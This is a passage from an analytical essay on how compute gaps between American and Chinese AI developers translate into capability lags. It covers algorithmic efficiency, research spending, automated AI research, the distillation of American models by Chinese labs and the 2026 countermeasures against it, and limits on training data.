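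| Innovation | Their classification | Gain from published results | Measured, 50 million | Measured, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (a smaller memory for earlier tokens) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
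| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (better use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent ones combined | Independent | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues correctly conclude that restricting chips can't stop all progress, because some innovations help even very small models. But their measurements don't cleanly separate innovations that depend on compute from those that don't. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these innovations would favour developers with less compute.

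The dependent ones became less harmful in the larger model but never reached a gain above 1. The gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model looks like an error, because the final loss was lower than the unmodified version's (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. All the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000, so the tests mostly measure how fast a model learns at the start.

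### What a tenfold gap costs

We can infer little about the leading Chinese developers from a gain that is small at 10^16 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 250 times the 2023 level in the reconstruction. Its biggest saving came from a mixture of experts, which may well be one of the methods that work best at large scale, and its runs were large enough to benefit from it.

The LSTM and Transformer curves imply that, among large training runs, the compute saved by using a Transformer instead of an LSTM shrinks by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold cut in compute. If a successor to the Transformer were equally important, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about half the leader's gain, and one with a hundredth would get a little over a quarter.

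A steeper curve also increases the disadvantage of having less compute. On LSTM curves, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has 17 percent more reducible error, and on Transformer curves it has 24 percent more. (Both are lower than the figures from the Chinchilla law because Gundlach and colleagues used different data and divided text into tokens differently.) But both sides have used Transformers for years, so today's scaling laws already include this disadvantage, and only new methods that favour scale would add to it.

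The dependence of efficiency gains on scale matters more for a developer whose compute budget doesn't grow. Using an earlier version of the reconstruction, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as training compute rose, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. A university or small company should therefore expect slower progress than the headline rates suggest. The Chinese laboratories that compete near the frontier are in a better position because their training runs also grow.

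### More compute for experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divide their research compute between final training runs and everything else. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with the estimated cost of training each company's released models, and did the same for OpenAI using earlier estimates. In the table below, the last four rows follow from the first two.

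| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research and training compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share that went to final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |
| OpenAI's advantage in final runs | | 15 times | 18 times |
| OpenAI's advantage in everything else | | 41 times | 24 times |

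On these figures, OpenAI's lead in experiments was even larger than its lead in final runs. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's spending is for 2024 and the Chinese figures each cover 12 months ending in 2025. "Everything else" includes producing training data and unreleased models, as well as running experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the figures overstate how much computation the experiments used. MiniMax's high share for final runs depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without that model, the share would be about 12 percent.

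If more experiments lead to more discoveries, the richest laboratories should make the most important ones, and they mostly have. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But this doesn't show that compute was the reason, because these companies also attract many of the best researchers. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

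Some of these discoveries also took little compute by today's standards. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the larger model in the original Transformer paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A single H100 running at 30 percent of its peak could train it in less than a day. The researchers must have run many other trials, but any serious AI company could now afford thousands of such runs. Finding the Chinchilla law took more compute, with hundreds of training runs.

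The next important method may be harder to find with small experiments. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look useless or harmful in a small test, as sparse attention did with 50 million parameters. Forethought argues that such methods become more obvious as compute grows, because researchers can see a large advantage even when they implement the method badly. A tenfold gap may not matter much, though. In the example with exponents of 0.15 and 0.18, a laboratory that can run tests of 10^23 FLOP would see a gain of 4.6, and one limited to 10^22 FLOP would see a gain of 3.2, so both would notice the improvement. The follower is at a real disadvantage only when a method starts to help just above the largest scale the follower can test.

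The best examples of innovation under scarcity are DeepSeek's compressed attention and its form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI sees them as signs that DeepSeek has excellent judgement about which ideas to try. They fit the argument that scarcity encourages innovation, but neither comes close to making up for a tenfold compute gap.

### Can researchers replace compute?

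A follower with few chips might still keep up in research if it had enough good researchers. They could design experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and discard bad ideas before testing them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute in this way. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

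They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. At σ = 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra compute. A company that wants to keep its research costs down will buy more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The size of its response reveals σ:

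ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gives σ = 2.58, so researchers and compute appear to be strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is not compute but the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. As those runs grow, so does the compute that each experiment needs. The equation therefore gains a term for training compute:

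ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

When compute is counted in near-full-size experiments instead of operations, σ is −0.10, which the data can't distinguish from zero, so researchers and experiments appear to be almost perfect complements. The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell over the decade, while the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which looks like a switch to a cheaper input if one counts operations, but like paying more for an irreplaceable one if one counts experiments.

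The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates aren't affected. But if it changed over time, both could be off, and they warn that the one for experiments "could be badly wrong". The assumption also fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, so changes in that number can't inform the second version. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements.

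Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI research could speed up without more compute, but their equations also bear on competition between developers. The version with complements may be more favourable to followers. It measures experiments relative to the size of a company's own training runs, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute for both experiments and training can run just as many experiments. On Denain and Wu's figures, other research compute cost OpenAI 9.4 times as much as its final training runs, compared with 7.1 times for Zhipu and 3.4 times for MiniMax, so OpenAI's advantage by this measure is only 1.3 to 2.7 times. But many useful experiments can be much smaller than a full training run, and for those total compute matters.

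If total compute counts instead, with the exponent of 0.53 inferred earlier from the AI Futures Project's assumptions, a leader with ten times the experiment compute and equally many researchers would make progress 3.4 times as fast. How much this widens the gap depends on how long the leader's discoveries stay private. If efficiency rises threefold a year and followers learn of each advance six months late, the leader's private advances multiply its effective compute by 1.7, so a tenfold compute gap would act like a 17-fold one. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, they multiply it by 3.2, and the gap would act like a 32-fold one. The observed lag of about six and a half months suggests that followers either learn of advances sooner than this or make up the loss in other ways.

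### When AI systems do the research

So far, a company with few chips has been able to hire as many researchers as a company with many. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers also depends on compute. With ten times the compute, the leader can run ten times as many experiments and AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's first version, this gives it ten times the research effort, whatever the value of σ. In the example above, the leader's advantage in research speed would rise from 3.4 times to 10 times, or somewhat less if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The leader's AI researchers would also be better, since they would run on its newest model. This argument is the strongest support for Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute turns into a lead in algorithms.

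If AI systems reached expert level without costing much more to run than today's, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The leading companies employ thousands. The supply of AI labour may also grow faster than compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips are the reason for the difference, export controls would leave Chinese developers further behind in AI labour than in raw compute.

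The laboratories' own figures show that they are rapidly increasing their use of AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

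The pace of progress hasn't yet changed to match. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would start to accelerate without more people or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on what companies report about their engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. At 9 percent per point, a year's gain of 14 points would more than triple productivity. Yet the best model has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sustained doubling of that rate.

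The reported gains may be exaggerated, or may apply to writing code but not to the slower parts of research. Or they may be real, but new ideas may have become harder to find, so that companies need higher productivity just to keep up the same pace.

Tasks that only people can do would limit the leader's advantage for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so more work on one can't easily replace work on another. If AI systems can't choose research directions well, for example, a leader that runs ten times as many of them will still have to wait for its people to choose. A follower with equally good people would then be less far behind in research than in compute. Experiments could slow everyone down in the same way. Chan and colleagues, citing Whitfill and Wu, describe the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck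 as mixed. Final training runs also take three months or more, and extra AI researchers can't easily shorten them.

If none of these limits holds, the leader could widen its lead quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, based on estimates of how much extra research effort has sped it up in the past. Followers could automate too and might stay only six months behind, but at that speed six months would bring as much progress as five years do now.

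## What followers gain from the leader's models and methods

Most efficiency gains help everyone who learns of them, so they leave the compute gap unchanged. Learning from the leader is the exception, because the leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from. A follower can copy methods that the leader has shown to work and distil the leader's models. Leaders also copy methods from followers, so only distillation clearly favours the follower. Distillation is probably worth a several-fold increase in training compute, though there is little evidence for this.

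### Copied methods

Methods spread through publications and through researchers who change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough, because other laboratories then know that the effort will pay off. Epoch AI gives two examples. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with a program called RoseTTAFold, although little public information about AlphaFold 2 was available. Several laboratories also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, some of them trained with several times less compute.

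Followers may also take their goals from the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022.

In principle, copying could save a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that if a leader spends most of its research budget finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer can get the same result for a fraction of the cost. Since final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, a follower that could skip everything else would make up for a tenfold gap.

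Real followers don't come close to that. Zhipu and MiniMax also put most of their research compute into other work. Even if copying explains the whole difference between their shares and OpenAI's, it saved Zhipu only about a fifth of its research compute and MiniMax a little over half.

American companies can copy in return, since Chinese laboratories publish much of what they find. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave examples in testimony to Congress in April 2026. Moonshot has described a form of attention that handles up to a million tokens with far less compute and memory, and Alibaba has worked hard on storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits. A leader that finds these methods useful can apply them to ten times as much compute.

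### What the student learns from the teacher

In distillation, people usually call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from its outputs the student.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "river" 60 percent, "lake" 30 percent and "sea" 10 percent, the student learns all three numbers. A company that sells access to its model doesn't normally reveal these probabilities, so a rival sees only the word "river". Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data in his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The student learns to predict text, as in pre-training, but a stronger model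 wrote it.

A follower can use the teacher for more than finished answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses: writing new training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and grading the student's own attempts. Grading is valuable when a task is hard to check. For example, it takes a strong model to judge whether a large program still works after someone has rewritten it in another language.

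Distillation saves the most compute on problems that the student rarely solves. Suppose the student solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate about a million tokens to find one correct solution, while the teacher can supply a solution using 10,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Finding a solution and training on it therefore takes the student about 34 times as much compute as training on the teacher's solution. If the student already solved half of the problems, the ratio would be only 1.7.

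This calculation leaves out training on failed attempts. It also assumes that a solution is equally instructive whoever wrote it, which is doubtful. When Alibaba trained a small Qwen3 model on a teacher model's finished answers, the student scored 55 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the student made its own attempts and the teacher assessed them, it scored 74.4 percent, with about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took. But Alibaba owned both models, so it could get much more detailed feedback from the teacher than a rival's customer can.

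The total saving also depends on the share of a model's training that distillation can replace. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques. A follower that skipped half of the training and did the rest as usual would need half the compute. For a fourfold saving, it would have to skip three-quarters. Larger gains are possible only if distillation also improves pre-training or lets a small model match a large one.

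### How much distillation improves a model

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for R1 and four students on AIME, MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
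|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH but loses most of the teacher's ability on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer that tested only on MATH would badly overestimate how much a small model can learn from its teacher.

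DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens. CNAS cites another Epoch AI estimate, of 6.4 billion tokens, for R1's own fine-tuning data. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, if Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is right.

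Distillation saved nearly all of the compute needed for reasoning training, but none of the compute needed to pre-train the student. MIRI estimated that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 3.8 × 10^24 for the 32-billion-parameter version if both were trained on the same data. That is slightly more than V3 took. In total, the student used about as much compute as R1 and did worse on all three tests.

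Epoch AI instead measures the gain by how much more pre-training an undistilled model would need to get the same score, which is several times more for GPQA and hundreds of times or more for MATH. These figures probably overstate the benefit of distillation, because the undistilled Qwen2.5 models had no comparable training in long reasoning. A follower that did its own reinforcement learning would get some of the same improvement without a teacher.

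Evidence on broader skills is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones that probably have several times as many parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require extensive factual knowledge.

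This is the evidence behind Ho's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The savings can be much larger for a developer that cares about only a few skills. But savings in tokens and parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute, and none of these cases involved a Chinese laboratory learning from an American frontier model.

### What Anthropic alleges

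In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. In September it reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. OpenAI and Google have published similar but less detailed accusations. Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column of the table applies his assumption to all of Anthropic's figures.

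| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges or messages | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Five companies together | September | over 180 million | 1.8 to 4.5 trillion |

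If the assumption of 10,000 tokens per message holds for the September figures, the five companies collected several hundred times as much text as DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to Qwen, but messages can be much shorter than that. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's requests concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, and MiniMax's on coding by AI agents. DeepSeek's were more varied. It asked Claude to reason about many subjects, grade answers, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

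The accused companies dispute at least the importance of these exchanges. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026), a report for the broadcaster VOA. Tom's Hardware reports that several other leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress. China has denied the American accusations too, according to the Associated Press.

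Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in July 2026. According to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. The article, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, also found that distillation had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use. Much of this distillation is meant to produce small, cheap models for factories and similar customers and has little to do with competition at the frontier.

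The counts come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text from both. Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's accusation could both be mostly true, since a company can collect millions of exchanges and still owe most of its latest model's improvement to something else.

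### From a 16-fold gap to six and a half months

IFP estimates that distillation halves a 13-month lag, and ChinaTalk describes the three inputs behind that estimate. The first is a 16-fold compute gap, which already counts the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The second is the 13-month lag itself, which is based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The third is the half of the lag that distillation recovers, which is based on the little evidence available, such as the R1 experiments. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so halving the lag removes two of them and leaves a fourfold gap.

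The remaining 6.5 months match the observed lag, but this isn't good evidence for IFP's estimate because we don't know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows faster, compute alone would put the follower fewer months behind, leaving a smaller difference to attribute to distillation. The next table shows how large the follower's special advantage must be to produce a 6.5-month lag.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag from a 16-fold gap alone | Advantage needed | Lag from a tenfold gap alone | Advantage needed |
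|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 times (implied by IFP) | 13.0 months | 4.0 times | 10.8 months | 2.5 times |
| 15 times | 12.3 months | 3.7 times | 10.2 months | 2.3 times |
| 30 times | 9.8 months | 2.5 times | 8.1 months | 1.6 times |
| 50 times | 8.5 months | 1.9 times | 7.1 months | 1.2 times |
| 80 times | 7.6 months | 1.5 times | 6.3 months | none |

Ho's best guess is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, that corresponds to the row for 50 times, where distillation would be worth less than a doubling of compute, even with a 16-fold gap.

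In another report, on the automation of AI research, IFP gives different figures. It puts the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and cites an estimate from the American AI industry that countering distillation could add about seven months. If a tenfold gap produced the resulting 15-month lag, effective compute would be growing only about sixfold a year. But IFP also says in the report that training efficiency alone may be rising at least tenfold a year. With growth in physical compute as well, a tenfold gap would produce a lag of about seven months even without distillation. The industry that made the estimate also stands to benefit from measures against its competitors.

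Other estimates are in the same range. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, the same proportion IFP calculated. Epoch AI's several-fold gain is also consistent with IFP's estimate, but both rely on the R1 experiments, so they aren't independent measurements.

### Would Chinese models be much worse without it?

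Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He points out that a strong model's outputs are hard to use well, and that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher. His main argument is that in reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's text can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Chinese laboratories' published research shows that they are very good at this kind of training.

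DeepSeek has also shown that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. Before it trained the final R1, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained V3, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though the resulting model was less polished and training was less efficient. A teacher's examples mainly help the student start solving problems that it would otherwise almost never solve.

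This limits what distillation can do, but it doesn't show that the foothold is worth little. In the calculation above, succeeding half the time rather than once in 100 attempts made a 20-fold difference in compute. Lambert also seems too quick to call DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By his own assumption, they contained up to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as it took to teach R1's reasoning to Qwen, although only some of the exchanges were about reasoning. He was also writing in February, when the alleged total was less than a tenth of what Anthropic reported in September.

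CNAS argues the opposite, saying that these companies are technically skilled and compete fiercely, so distilling models would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation is worth the expense. A company would also do it for a small improvement if the expense were low enough.

By CNAS's figures, dividing the tokens collected from Claude equally among the three companies named in February would give each 50 to 130 billion, or eight to 21 times the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data. That is about one order of magnitude more, though CNAS says each share would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". The actual split was also unequal, with MiniMax having about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek 1 percent.

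Its third argument is that China has few companies that sell expert-written data or practice tasks for AI models, so its laboratories must be getting such material from American models. But they may do so only because it is cheaper. American laboratories pay doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write out solutions. If distillation stopped, Chinese laboratories could hire China's many experts to do the same and teach their models the same skills, though this would cost more and take longer.

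CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but that could be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on them.

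In an interview with CFR, Chris McGuire goes further than CNAS and says that distillation recovers much of an enormously expensive training process "at effectively no cost". However, someone still pays for the messages sent to the model. Lambert regards distillation partly as a way for a company that has money but can't get chips to buy compute, since it pays to use a rival's model that runs on the rival's chips. If he is right, some of what looks like Chinese efficiency is American compute that isn't counted.

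### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to cut off this supply. They moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that had exposed their models' reasoning before they answer, and they improved their detection of large-scale collection. Anthropic also began charging for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic may lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue because of its measures.

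Distillers who had been collecting 180 million messages every five months would still get 1.8 million to 18 million after the 90 to 99 percent cut that Anthropic reports. The higher figure is more than the total Anthropic complained about in February. Under Lambert's assumption, the lower figure is at least 18 billion tokens, over four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Losing the hidden reasoning may therefore hurt distillers more than losing volume.

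If IFP is right and the restrictions work, Chinese models' lag should gradually grow from about six and a half months to about 13. If Lambert is right, it should change little. The first reports of trouble came in late November. Lin Feng cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is struggling with the new limits on distillation.

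However, the US restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad at almost the same time, and the sources blame that restriction for most of these delays. One said it could push back GLM-5.5, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes that the company loses all its overseas compute. But some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. So the chip rule may not yet have reduced these companies' compute much, though they and their suppliers could have changed their plans in advance.

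Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the loss of distillation to show up first in the updates that companies release between their big models, because those updates consist mostly of post-training. The loss of chips should mainly delay the flagship models, which need large pre-training runs. By this reasoning, the delay of GLM-5.5 suggests a lack of chips, while an unusually weak update would suggest a loss of distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, looks like such an update. But the index had changed its tests, so measuring Moonshot's gain would require running K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same ones.

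The two restrictions also reinforce each other. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's observation that distilling at scale takes substantial compute, so a company with fewer chips can make less use of the data it still gets. IFP adds that small student models learn less from a large teacher, as the Qwen2.5 scores show, and chip limits keep student models small. Even perfect data on Chinese releases might not be enough to separate the effects of the two restrictions.

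It is too early to see a large change in the lag in any case. A follower's lag can grow by at most one month per month, and it grows that fast only if the follower stops improving altogether. By early December, the measures against distillation had been in place for at most three or four months, while the lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. The increase to nine months that Tom's Hardware considers possible would require Chinese progress to have almost stopped for two and a half months.

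ByteDance may offer a cleaner comparison, since it reportedly stopped distilling other companies' models in July, before the new chip rule. According to the Hindustan Times, ByteDance's founder acknowledged that stopping was causing the company to fall behind.

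## Data limits and the shift to reinforcement learning

A shortage of text for pre-training would help followers, because leaders could no longer use their extra compute to train on more data. Reinforcement learning also helped followers at first, when it took little compute. It now takes up much of the leaders' compute and needs practice tasks that cost money, so it probably favours the leaders more than it used to.

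### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text that is good enough for training, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. They expect developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, the text would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers who train small models on a lot of text will run out with much less compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, a ninth of the estimated stock, with about a five-thousandth of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

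American and Chinese developers train mostly on the same text. Qian notes that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, that platforms like WeChat block outside crawlers, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another.

The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how this shared limit could affect a tenfold compute gap. Once the data can't grow, extra compute can only go into a larger model, so ten times the compute cuts the formula's model-size term to 45 percent of its previous value but leaves the data term unchanged. The table uses the 2024 constants and a limit of 300 trillion tokens. The last column gives the compute gap that would produce the same ratio of errors if text were unlimited.

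| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's reducible error relative to leader's | Equivalent gap with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.51 times | 10 times |
| 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.39 times | 6 times |
| 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 1.21 times | 3 times |
| 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 4 × 10^31 FLOP | 1.11 times | 1.8 times |

The gap still has its full effect in the first row, where the leader has just reached the limit, but most of the advantage has gone by the last row. These are extreme extrapolations, since even the leader in the second row would need a model with over 200 trillion parameters. But Villalobos and colleagues get a similar result from the 2022 constants. They calculate that training larger models on a fixed stock of text brings gains worth up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, and then progress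 stops.

A shortage of text makes the follower's lag matter less, because the leader improves less during it, but the lag is just as long. With the same methods and text, the follower reaches the leader's result only when it has the compute that the leader used. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, a tenfold gap means a lag of 17 months whether or not text is scarce.

### Training on the same text again

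Developers can train on the same text more than once, and each pass through it is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. For each model, they worked out how much fresh text would have lowered the loss by as much as the repeated text did. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

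2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs. That is five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

With a fixed amount of text, extra compute eventually stops helping. For half a billion unique tokens, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Training that model takes about 43 times as much compute as a single pass over the same text with a model of about 20 million parameters, the size best suited to one pass. Beyond that point, larger models and more epochs both increase the loss, because the model increasingly memorises its training text. A follower that reached this point would have fully caught up in pre-training, however much compute the leader had.

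But the limit depends on the training method. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated data to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Using ten times the standard weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero throughout training, which makes memorising harder.

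*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best model that could be trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute, because, by its figures, pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 percent. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but performance kept improving with model size when they used weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the performance their best method approaches as compute increases.

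This restores part of the leader's advantage, because averaging eight models takes eight times the training compute of one, which a developer short of chips can't easily supply. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one and kept 83 percent of the gain. The distilled model takes little compute to run, but the developer still has to train all eight first.

### Writing new text with models

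Developers can also have a model write more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model first rewrites each web document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that such text works best mixed with ordinary web text. For every prompt tested, a model trained only on synthetic text did worse than one trained on the mixture. Rewriting also made low-quality pages useful, so it can enlarge the stock of usable text.

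Larger models may benefit more from synthetic text. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion. The larger model wasn't tested above 25 percent, so its best share may be higher.

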